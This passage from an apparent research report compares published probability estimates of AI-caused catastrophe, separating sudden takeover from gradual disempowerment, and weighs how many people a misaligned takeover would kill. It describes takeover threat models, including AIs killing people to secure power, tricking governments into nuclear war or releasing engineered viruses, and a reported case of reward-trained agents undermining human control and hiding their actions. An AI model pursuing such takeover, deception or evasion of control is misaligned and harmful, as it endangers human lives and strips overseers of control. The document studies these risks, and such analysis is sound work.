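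These are mostly reasons to doubt a sudden takeover this century, and much weaker reasons to doubt a gradual one. The gradual scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe takes place in a world where institutions adopt AI task by task over many decades, though the sceptics expected such a world to go better. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Another, who gave 0.2% to existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, had put extinction by 2200 at 4% on a different forecasting platform.

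A late loss of control could still be sudden, since humans could keep control until 2449 and then lose it in a week. The remaining tasks that need humans might also protect people while they lasted, because workers the economy needs have some bargaining power. So the sceptics' timetable lowers the chance of gradual disempowerment by 2100 but makes it a larger share of the remaining risk.

A question with a deadline can also fail to count a slow catastrophe. The sceptic who gave 4% for 2200 asked why an AI that never died would hurry, when it could get rid of people by slowly sterilising them. This might kill nobody within any five-year window and leave billions alive in 2100. The main question would count it only if a lasting collapse had begun by then, and the check question would not count it at all.

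The sceptics made these forecasts in spring 2023, and the superforecasters in the earlier tournament turned out to have badly underestimated AI progress. If the sceptics made the same mistake, AI may displace humans well before 2450. But their timetable depended more on how long the world would take to rely on AI than on how soon AI would become capable, and success on mathematics problems and other benchmarks is weak evidence of how quickly that reliance will grow.

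## Personal estimates that put numbers on both routes

A few people in AI safety have published estimates that at least partly divide the risk between a sudden takeover and a slow decline, which Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask their participants to do. These estimates appear in blog posts, interviews and comment threads, and each person chose their own definitions and deadlines. Unlike a panel's medians, a single person's figures ought to add up.

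### Christiano's 46%, branch by branch

In April 2023, *My views on "doom"* (Christiano, 2023) gave the most detailed set of estimates, covering several versions of the question. Christiano used "AI takeover" to mean a world governed by AI systems, after people had failed to build systems that share their values or care much about helping them. He thought this world might not be terrible, but expected it to be pretty bad on average. He also allowed for the possibility that AI leaves people alone but speeds up technological change so much that something else kills them soon afterwards.

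His main estimates form a tree:

- Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI: **46%**
  - AI systems take over: **22%**
    - The systems that people build take over: 15%
    - Those systems don't, but they build smarter ones that do: 7%
  - Most humans die without an AI takeover: **9%**
  - Something else goes permanently wrong: **15%**

The last two branches follow by subtraction. Christiano attributed 11 of his 20 percentage points for the death of most humans to a takeover, which leaves 9 for other causes. Subtracting 22 and 9 from 46 leaves 15. This assumes that the death of most humans is irreversible, which it might not be. Christiano told a reader that he had been imprecise here because he had assumed that most people dying without a takeover was about as likely as extinction.

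None of Christiano's branches matches the sudden or the gradual route exactly. He defined takeover by who ends up in charge, so both a coup and a slow loss of influence could lead to it. The later takeover, to which he gave 7 points, sounds more gradual because AI systems would by then be building their own successors, but the final step could still be abrupt. He also thought nearly all of the takeover risk fell within ten years of powerful AI, so even a slow takeover would be much quicker than the decades people usually associate with gradual disempowerment.

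The 9 points for other deaths belong to neither route. Christiano said he wouldn't call such deaths "from AI", although he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting. The remaining 15 points could include some gradual failures. One reader summarised them as the risk of humanity "going crazy" after getting AI, and a permanent dictatorship run by humans would also fit there. So the gradual part of Christiano's 46% could range from almost nothing to 37 points, which is the takeover estimate plus these 15 points.

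He estimated that AI doesn't take over in 78 of 100 futures, but that in 24 of those 78, or 31%, humanity ruins its prospects some other way within ten years. Another commenter, who had similar numbers for takeover, disagreed mainly about the other dangers, because they thought the world was very robust and that derailing it would take active effort.

Christiano warned that his percentages had half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% for takeover by systems that people build had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. With so much noise, the difference between 9 and 11 points isn't meaningful. At most, the tree shows that he thought takeover made up roughly half of the risk.

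The estimates also allow for people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano thought the 15% would be about 50% if people made no effort to avoid a takeover, although he wasn't sure the idea of "no effort" was coherent. Two people who agree about how dangerous the technology is could therefore report very different risks if one expects governments and companies to respond better.

### Critch's two stages

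Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, gave separate estimates for the two routes in 2024. He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first few AGI systems (roughly, AI with human-level general abilities) in a way that led to extinction. He gave an additional 50% chance that people would survive that stage but gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, which left a 15% chance of survival.

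When a reader asked whether the two routes overlapped, Critch said they didn't. If an early loss of control led to deaths through an automated economy, he counted them in the 35%, because nobody could have prevented them once control was gone. The gradual route therefore takes 50 of the remaining 65 percentage points, so by his estimates, a humanity that survived the arrival of AGI would still have about a 77% chance of dying out through the slow handover.

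Of the 35 points, Critch expected 28 to be settled by 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. Of the 50 points, he placed 80% between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. When he quoted this passage in a reply to a reader, it gave 80% of 50% as 44%, but the post now has the correct figure, 40%. The dated portions add up to 68 points, but he told the same reader that he expected the full 85% by 2050.

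On this timetable, the "gradual" route takes only ten or twenty years. Companies automate industry after industry until the automated ones can sustain an economy without people, and then pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict kills everyone. Critch called this "effectively consensual" for at least a small fraction of humanity. He expected 1–10% of people to tolerate the process and gain power from it until they died too. His main evidence was his conversations with hundreds of colleagues, a surprising number of whom seemed comfortable with AI replacing humanity. He guessed that the share among AI developers was above 1% and perhaps as high as 10%. This is a personal impression of one profession, and being comfortable with an idea in conversation is very different from helping it happen.

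Which route a forecaster considers more likely can depend on the cutoff date. The reader who asked about overlap doubted that people would die from industrial decline, because AI capable of causing extinction within a decade could presumably do it faster. Critch agreed for extinctions complete by 2035, most of which he expected to come from an early loss of control. He gives the gradual route the larger probability only when the question runs to 2050.

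Critch's gradual route also ends with nobody alive, so counting only extinction would remove none of his 85%.

### Duvenaud's 70–80%

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and previously led a team at Anthropic that tested whether its models were aligned. In August 2025, the interviewer Rob Wiblin asked him to split his risk estimate between acute and gradual disempowerment. He gave only a total, a 70–80% chance of doom by 2100.

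By "doom", Duvenaud meant a world in which he could see that almost everything he valued had been destroyed. People might not literally be dead. They might, for example, have been forced to become poor-quality digital copies that nobody ever ran. Whatever then directed civilisation would no longer steer it towards anything he considered worthwhile. This is a potential-based definition that uses one person's values as the standard.

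Wiblin asked what Duvenaud's estimate would be if he valued a future full of intelligent beings doing things he doesn't currently find beautiful. Duvenaud said 5–10%. The danger would then be that a stable ruling power permanently locked in the wrong values. Most of his 70–80% therefore depends on regarding humanity's replacement by more competitive beings as a disaster, even if those beings are interesting. He acknowledged this and called himself "very parochial" for caring so much whether he and his family died.

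In the future Duvenaud thinks most likely, humanity gets partway along the gradual route and then either fails at alignment or faces a much faster takeover. This report counts such mixed futures as takeovers, so even his most likely future belongs mainly to the sudden route. His number is therefore not an estimate of gradual disempowerment, though he co-wrote the paper. He still considered conventional research on loss of control massively underfunded.

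Duvenaud expects the early part of the gradual route to look good for the average person, with cheap goods, better services and perhaps a long period of comfort. He expects the frightening part to come later, when the machine economy has doubled enough times to make land, energy or some other basic resource scarce, though he had no strong opinion about which. If the economy took longer to reach that point, his probability by 2100 would fall.

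### When people lose power to other people

Some estimates combine disempowerment by AI with a concentration of power among humans. A commenter on the post announcing *Gradual Disempowerment* gave about a 40% chance to "something in the ballpark" of gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. The commenter also gave a 20% chance that AI systems would scheme against people, and about 10% that this would lead to a direct takeover once developers had taken precautions.

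The 40% for the gradual route is four times the estimate for the sudden one, but it covers a world in which a few executives or officials own all the AI as well as one in which everyone is disempowered. The commenter was replying to someone who thought such a concentration of power much more plausible than complete disempowerment. The commenter wanted people to take complete disempowerment more seriously too, but didn't say how much of the 40% to assign to it.

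Tom Davidson studies how AI could help small groups seize power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans in a world that has solved technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Someone who put the chance of a misalignment catastrophe at 20% would then put the chance of this kind of gradual disempowerment at about 2%.

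Davidson and the commenter might agree about a good deal despite their seemingly contradictory ratios, because the commenter counts power concentration as part of the gradual route and Davidson counts it on the other side. If 35 of the commenter's 40 points were for rule by a human elite, only 5 would be left for the disempowerment of everybody, half as much as for direct takeover. Davidson also set aside gradual decline involving mildly misaligned AI, which he found more believable than the version with aligned AI but still unconvincing. He called his notes "very rough" and had spent only a couple of days on them.

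In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the most recent estimate with an explicit second stage. He defines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to do so. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that humanity's potential will be permanently curtailed in some other way. The causes he lists include partly misaligned AI, AI aligned to an abhorrent regime, and a nuclear war or engineered pandemic before superintelligence arrives.

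If every AI in the first group succeeds, the second stage applies to the other 80% and adds 24 percentage points (30% of 80%), for a total of 44%. This is close to Christiano's 46%, and the 30% is close to the 31% implied by Christiano's tree for futures without a takeover. The match is partly luck, because the two men draw the line between the stages in different places. Yet Alexander gives his p(doom) as 20%, so two people with rather similar expectations could report numbers that differ by a factor of two.

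His first stage includes both sudden and gradual routes. People could pass the point of no return because an AI had become able to kill everyone at once, or because AI controlled so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. In the future he considers most likely, AI automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and the point of no return comes around the same time. Much of the slow handover would therefore have happened by the time any AI could attack.

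Alexander keeps his estimate at 20% even though he sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. The estimate would fall to 12% if he assumed that such a pause would prevent catastrophe, but he doesn't lower it, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger. He puts the true figures a few points either side of 20%, and concedes that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

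A small online poll of people interested in effective altruism suggests that many wouldn't count disempowerment as doom. The organiser asked for the mildest scenario that respondents would still call doom, and about 80% of the 21 who answered chose something worse than disempowerment. One participant gave a 15% chance of mass death if AGI is built, and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass death. They considered even gentle AI rule to be doom if it kept humans from settling space, so they included the 60% in their total for doom, but most of the other respondents would have left it out.

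### Estimates with short deadlines

Several prominent estimates from 2026 cover ten years or less and concern outcomes that are easier to imagine as sudden. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that the danger was real. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his personal estimate that the chance is more than 10% within the next decade.

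Hubinger's estimate is for AI killing all humans, the narrowest definition here. It excludes takeovers that leave survivors and extinction after about 2036, so his total for existential catastrophe must be at least as high and could be much higher. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models low but worried that AI might soon improve itself enough to become an existential threat. He didn't explain how it would kill people. His concern about rapid self-improvement points towards the sudden route, but he gave no probability for either route.

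News coverage then grouped his number with estimates of different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists it with Dario Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many disasters that people would survive.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, gave a higher number for a broader outcome. After the Summit on Existential Security published its survey results in 2026, someone asked him for the probability of human extinction within ten years, and he instead gave about 35% for an AI takeover in that time. He added that takeover was the main reason he expected huge numbers of deaths in the next decade. He also thinks many takeovers would leave survivors, so his estimate for extinction would be well below 35% and might not be far from Hubinger's.

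Shlegeris and Critch both gave 35% for the early danger, though Critch counted only losses of control that end in extinction. Critch's total is much higher because it includes his second stage. Shlegeris gave no figure for what might happen to people who avoid a takeover. He may think the gradual route is unlikely, or he may simply not have been asked about it.

Christiano's newest estimates cover even shorter periods. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, appointed him to its board and its safety committee in September 2026. In a post about the appointment, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The percentages presumably refer to catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, which is the subject of the post.

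Christiano describes a fast route in which AI companies might fully automate their own research within several months to several years. The automated researchers would then improve their successors, and within six months they might make more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade. He thinks this would produce superintelligence. Companies train today's AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he sees signs in recent incidents that this can lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently and thinks most people could then die.

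It would be a mistake to conclude from 22% in 2023 and 15% in 2026 that he has become less worried. The clock for the earlier number started when somebody built powerful AI, however late that was. The clock for the newer one started in September 2026, so every future in which superintelligence takes longer than three years lowers it. If he gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving in that period, and thought all the risk came from it, his 15% would imply a 30% risk in the futures where it did arrive. (The 50% is invented for illustration.)

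The two 2026 figures also imply that he expects the danger to increase, since a constant risk of 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, less than his 15%. That may read too much into them, because he repeated his old warning that such numbers aren't precise or stable. Some readers of the statement suspected that his new position had made him tone down the wording, though one of them found it stark by his standards.

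The slower failures he described in 2019 would also take longer than three years, so the new numbers aren't evidence that he has changed his mind about them.

### Definitions and deadlines compared

| Who and when | What has to happen | Deadline | Probability | Could most people survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI systems that don't share human values govern the world | Mostly within ten years of powerful AI | 22% | Yes |
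| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future, by any route | Ten years after powerful AI | 46% | Yes |
| Critch, 2024 | Humanity loses control of an early AGI and dies out | 2040 for most of the risk | 35% | No |
| Critch, 2024 | Humanity gradually cedes control and dies out | About 2050 | 50% | No |
| Duvenaud, 2025 | Almost everything he values is gone | 2100 | 70–80% | Yes |
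| Commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* | Gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or loss of democracy | None given | About 40% | Yes |
| Commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* | Scheming AI takes over directly | None given | About 10% | Yes |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takes over | Ten years | About 35% | Yes |
| Alexander, June 2026 | The first AIs that people can't stop want to eliminate humanity | None given | 20% | Not if the AIs succeed |
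| Alexander, June 2026 | Humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in another way | None given | 24% (30% of the remaining 80%) | Yes |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | No |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Humanity loses control catastrophically and irreversibly | One year, or three years | 4%, or 15% | Yes |

Few of the rows can be fairly compared with each other. Hubinger's estimate and the first part of Critch's are the closest match, because both concern extinction and cover periods that end within a few years of each other. Critch gave 28% to an early loss of control that would kill everyone before 2040. Hubinger gave only a lower bound, "over 10%", which is as compatible with 11% as with 28%.

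Only Critch gives separate probabilities for outcomes close to each route, with a rule that stops them overlapping. The commenter also gives two probabilities, but one of them includes rule by a human elite. Christiano and Alexander each have a second category that mixes slow failures with wars and dictatorships. Nobody in the table gives a probability that all humans permanently lose their influence while AI never seizes power and most people live, which is the one outcome that would settle most arguments about the gradual route.

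Other people divide their estimates by outcome, without specifying whether the catastrophe would be gradual or sudden. By one listener's account, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a 12% chance of doom and at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050. If so, extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of his total risk. The listener thought this share was far too high, and gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. Their estimates of extinction by 2050 are therefore close, although the listener's estimate of doom is five times Buterin's.

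The table includes only people who happened to publish a number, often because something prompted them to, so it is not a representative sample of AI safety researchers or of any other group. Hubinger was responding to a colleague's resignation, and Shlegeris to a reader's question. Someone who thinks the total risk is about 1% has little reason to split it by route and publish the result.

The high estimates for the gradual route also come from people who work on it. Duvenaud co-wrote the best-known paper on the subject, and before publishing his 50% estimate, Critch had spent years writing about how competing AI systems could push humans out of the economy. Their work may have given them good reasons for high numbers, or they may have taken it up because they already found the danger plausible. Researchers who specialise in deceptive or power-seeking AI could have the opposite bias.

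These people also didn't form their views independently. They read and answer one another's posts, and Alexander says he mostly defers to a forecasting group on when powerful AI will arrive. The commenter whose numbers resembled Christiano's in 2023 guessed that the resemblance mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject.

Averaging the estimates would produce a number with no clear meaning. Critch's 50% and the commenter's 40% average to 45%, but the first is the chance that everyone will be dead by about 2050, and the second includes the loss of democracy at any time.

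## How many people would die in an AI takeover

Christiano's and Shlegeris's estimates of the chance of an AI takeover include takeovers that many people would survive. Counting only extinction leaves those takeovers out, so it can remove much of the sudden risk as well as the gradual risk. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to sudden takeover and 10% to gradual disempowerment that leaves people alive. If every sudden takeover killed everyone, counting only extinction would reduce the total from 30% to 20%. If only one in four did, the total would fall to 5%, and 15 of the 25 percentage points removed would come from sudden takeover.

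Ryan Greenblatt, who had criticised the 2023 forecasting study for leaving out takeovers with survivors, estimated the death toll step by step in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of living people would die, averaged across the possible takeovers, and that there is about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

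Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with these figures. Combined with his 35% estimate for a takeover within ten years, they imply about a 9% chance that such a takeover happens and eventually kills everyone.

### What counts as takeover and extinction

Greenblatt defines takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation, against their developers' intentions and with no other human group controlling them. He excludes AIs that gain power by paying or trading with people and largely keep their agreements. This rules out the peaceful buyout he had described in response to the forecasting study, so his fatality figures are of little use for estimating how many people would die after such a buyout.

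Greenblatt defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He doesn't count it as death when people knowingly choose to stop existing or agree to become uploads, which are digital copies of their minds that run on computers. But he does count some cases in which the body stays alive, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it.

His window includes slow extinctions that a forecast ending in 2100 would exclude. He told a reader that he imagined most of the deaths happening within a few years, but that full extinction might take considerably longer.

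### How the 25% adds up

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, including the 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |

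The largest risk comes after the AIs have taken over. They might expand industry so fast that it boils the oceans, or take the Earth apart for materials. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it. He gives an 85% chance that they will have at least a small motivation to keep people alive and an 80% chance that a small motivation would be enough, so the chance of both is roughly 70%. After adjusting for a 30% chance that the motivation is large and for the possibility that the AIs don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people.

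AIs might also want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. People feature so heavily in training that an AI could develop preferences about them which living humans don't satisfy. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific.

Finally, AIs might kill people to win power or keep it, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. Greenblatt thinks the death toll could be close to zero or include most of humanity. Weaker AIs would probably kill more people, because they would find it harder to win any other way.

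The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Treating them as successive hazards gives about 22% (1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. In the 75% of takeovers that don't end in extinction, he estimates that about 35% of people die on average. That adds 26 percentage points to the expected share of people killed, for a total of about 50%.

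### Why keeping people alive might cost very little

Greenblatt's numbers depend mostly on the argument that an AI would lose very little by keeping people alive. An AI with effectively all power could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, move people into them, and then continue expanding. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, some distant galaxies would move permanently out of reach during the delay, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually use. An AI that cared about people even that much could accept the loss to save them.

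People kept alive by an AI that cared about them only slightly might not have good lives. The AI could still destroy the biosphere and keep them in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as uploads. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than either option, but Greenblatt thinks even that would probably take less than a billionth of those available.

Christiano had made the same argument two years earlier, in the comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He estimated that sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources today is about $100 a year. He pointed out that most societies would spend far more than that on many goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions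 of people. This fits his 22% probability of takeover, of which he attributed 11 percentage points to futures in which most humans die.

An AI might have this slight motivation because training happened to give it some concern for people, or because it expects something in return. Greenblatt suggests that aliens it met later might reward it for having kept humans alive. He also includes acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate each do what the other would want, because each can predict how the other reasons. He guessed that 60% of his hope came from trade and 40% from AIs that simply care.

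Greenblatt's mortality estimate depends heavily on bargains with aliens. He became a bit less optimistic during the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade with aliens would give them enough reason to do so, provided that they cared about such trade and nobody offered more for some other outcome. He also raised to about 35% his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, and put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25%. It isn't clear whether that 25% covers industrial expansion alone. If it does, his total for extinction from all three causes rises to about a third.

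### Could people survive by being useful?

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) offers a reason why even a selfish superintelligence might show restraint. In its model, the AI chooses whether to trade with people or steal from them. If people can flee, unlimited theft drives them away and leaves the AI less to take later. If they are trapped, the AI still does better by taking only some of what they make. People can also threaten to produce only what they need to survive, which forces a patient AI to pay in advance for goods it would otherwise have stolen.

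This works only if people make something the AI wants and can't get more cheaply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author and a founder of MIRI, disputes that assumption in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He accepts the standard economic result that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but notes that it assumes both sides go on existing. After cars arrived, it wasn't always profitable to keep horses fed, and some went to glue factories. A superintelligence might similarly get more from the land and sunlight that people use than from anything people could sell it. The economic model therefore seems most relevant to an early period when AI still needs human work.

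### Whether slight concern would save anyone

Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence could keep humans alive with a tiny share of its resources. He calculates that if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. But Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave the gap merely because it easily could, just as Arnault won't send a stranger $77 unless he wants to.

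Greenblatt agrees that AIs with no reason to keep people alive would let them die, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely AIs are to have such a reason. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky accepts that a very tiny amount of care would be enough to spare humanity, but says that instilling it is basically as hard as making an AI care completely. He compares this to writing an operating system that only occasionally behaves like Windows 11, which would still require programmers to write all of Windows 11.

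Greenblatt and Christiano think AIs could come to care a little about humans without anybody engineering it. Humans give some weight to what weaker creatures want, even though they evolved without anyone designing them to be kind. Christiano expects AI preferences to be messy too, with many chances for some concern to develop. He could see the probability that an AI would care a little being as low as 50%, but not 10%. One reader of Greenblatt's notes replied that this generalises from a single example, since humans are the only advanced minds observed so far. Another put the probability that AIs would care even a little at only 10–15%, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens.

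Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book, that even an AI that did care might care about the wrong thing. They imagine an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might edit people to suit its other preferences, much as human conservationists might remove the most agonising parasites from nature if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these outcomes, but they think very few ways of caring slightly about humanity would lead to a future people would like.

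Their examples give more reason to doubt that the future will be good than to doubt that people will survive. Several leave people alive in a world that is cruel, stagnant or controlled by an AI, and counting only extinctions would leave those out. The editing example is different because drastic changes made without consent count as death under Greenblatt's definition.

An AI that cares slightly about humans might still not spare them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared it to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than devoting 1% of the pantry to apples. Likewise, an AI that gave up one galaxy out of a billion to save the Earth would still lose a whole galaxy, and it might always have a better use for one. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different sort of caring, in which the AI would give up a tiny fraction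 of its resources no matter how much else it could do with them. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The commenter thought this described humans well but was a bad fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for achieving its goals.

Greenblatt allowed for some failures of this kind in his 20%. An impatient AI might consider even a month's delay a large loss. An AI might also never get around to a very low priority, as tends to happen in human organisations. Competition between AIs could be worse, because an AI that paused for a few days might lose a large share of everything to a rival that didn't. Christiano considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If he is right, humanity's survival depends more on whether the AIs can agree to slow down together than on how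 kind each one is.

### How certain Yudkowsky and Soares are

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts in its title that nobody would survive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues, much as Bostrom does, that an indifferent AI would kill people for resources and to remove a threat. People might build a second superintelligence, and he thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill them than to guard against that forever. He adds that the AI could burn the biosphere for energy, and that the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed or dismantled the Sun.

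Christiano called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely by using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter observed that several superintelligent police for every person would use little energy compared with what people need to live.

In the same discussion, Soares made a weaker claim than his book's title does. He said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. In a separate exchange with Christiano about whether an AI's slight kindness would save people, he wasn't sure he would put more than 90% on his own view.

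Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as death. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he expects most people to regard the destruction of their bodies as death. He would also say an AI had killed us if it replaced humanity with an optimised imitation. Greenblatt wouldn't count being uploaded as death if the person would accept it on reflection.

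The number of people a takeover would kill hardly matters if existential catastrophes are defined by the loss of humanity's potential. Yudkowsky and Soares think that confining humanity to a terrarium would waste almost the entire universe, and Greenblatt agrees that survivors would be disempowered and that the future would probably be much worse. They could all count nearly every misaligned takeover as an existential catastrophe. One commenter objected that most people care more about whether their families live than about distant galaxies, and that telling them death is almost certain would mislead them if that isn't true.

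### Whether AIs would kill to win

Greenblatt's estimate of deaths during the takeover is fairly low, partly because human coups, he says, kill surprisingly few people. Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doubted the comparison, because people who seize a country usually want to rule its population, while AIs might have no use for one. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would also face the risk that people might launch missiles or build a rival AI. Once it had enough robots to manage without people, it could eliminate that risk by releasing an engineered virus.

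Greenblatt answered that mass killing can provoke a stronger response, and that a patient AI might do better by building power quietly. He also questioned whether killing 90% of people would help an AI much more than killing 30%. Another reader suggested that AIs could trick governments into a nuclear war. Greenblatt guessed that a large one would kill less than a quarter of humanity, including deaths from nuclear winter. The reader conceded that their information was probably out of date.

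In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin says he expects an AI takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and would then either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He therefore finds it hard to see how billions could die while the rest lived on undisturbed. He also argues that defences tend to fail all at once. For example, hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. He draws a loose analogy with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

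Levin's argument is weakest on resistance, because Greenblatt's scenario starts with AIs holding effectively all power, and people already confined to shelters couldn't do much about the oceans. But the argument is still a good reason to doubt that deaths would cluster around 50%, and Greenblatt's average could be right even if they didn't.

| Levin's outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
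| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills less than 1% of people | 63% |

Levin's percentages cover every outcome he considers, whereas Greenblatt's are conditional on takeover, so Levin's 63% includes futures in which people stay in control. He says his numbers imply that, if there is a takeover, about 89% of people would die in expectation. That figure follows if takeover happens in exactly the 37% of futures covered by the first two rows, and if half the population dies on average in the second: (29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 89%.

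On that reading, Levin's calculation contains no takeovers that kill fewer than 1% of people. If 10 of his 63 points were bloodless takeovers, expected deaths given takeover would fall to about 70% of people, and extinction or near-extinction would follow 62% of takeovers instead of 78%. The chance of literal extinction must be lower than these figures, by an unknown amount, because his first row includes outcomes in which people live on in zoos.

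Such estimates can also change a lot with further thought. One commenter on Soares's 2023 post first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then revised this to perhaps 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. Under the commenter's revised estimates, defining collapse as the death of more than half the population would count about twice as much of the takeover risk as setting the threshold at 99%.

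### What past newcomers did

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the risk using reference classes, which are groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, rather than a particular takeover scenario. For each class, he measured how often the events led to extinction and how much of the available resources the newcomer ended up controlling.

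He gave the most weight to the arrival of unusually intelligent species. About half of all large animal species went extinct shortly after humans reached them. But as far as he knew, the other great apes had caused no extinctions, so he also divided that figure by eight, the number of great ape species, which gives 6.25%. Dividing by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.11%. The estimate therefore depends greatly on whether superhuman AI resembles humans or intelligent animals in general.

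Other classes included known threats such as asteroids, which gave about 0.005%, and earlier inventions that had seemed dangerous, which gave about 4%. Freitas-Groff notes that the 4% figure depends heavily on his initial statistical assumption, because no invention has wiped out humanity.

Across all the classes, his average for human extinction from AI by 2070 was between 0.03% and 4%, depending on how he averaged them. His average for AI control of the resources people now hold was 16–26%. He concluded that the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, should fall between the two ranges. He called the exercise rough and said afterwards that his own final estimates were all higher than these starting points.

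Much of the higher range measures a share of resources, such as the share that governments and companies control today or the share of the economy that AI might automate, so the range isn't a probability of takeover. An AI could do a fifth of the world's work while people remained in charge, and Freitas-Groff acknowledges that AI control might even increase human potential.

Dividing one range by the other is a poor way to estimate the share of takeovers that would end in extinction. Using ordinary averages gives about 24%, close to Greenblatt's 25%. Using geometric averages, which give very small estimates much more weight, gives about 0.1%.

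## Arguments over how much probability the gradual route deserves

Andrew Critch gives the gradual route a 50% chance of ending humanity, while Tom Davidson's rough ratio would put a slow loss of control with well-aligned AI at a few per cent. People can disagree this much even if they agree on how capable AI will become. Much of the argument is about whether institutions serve people because people are in charge of them or because they need people to run.

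### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. These systems serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence this gives people is easy to miss, since nobody has ever lived without it.

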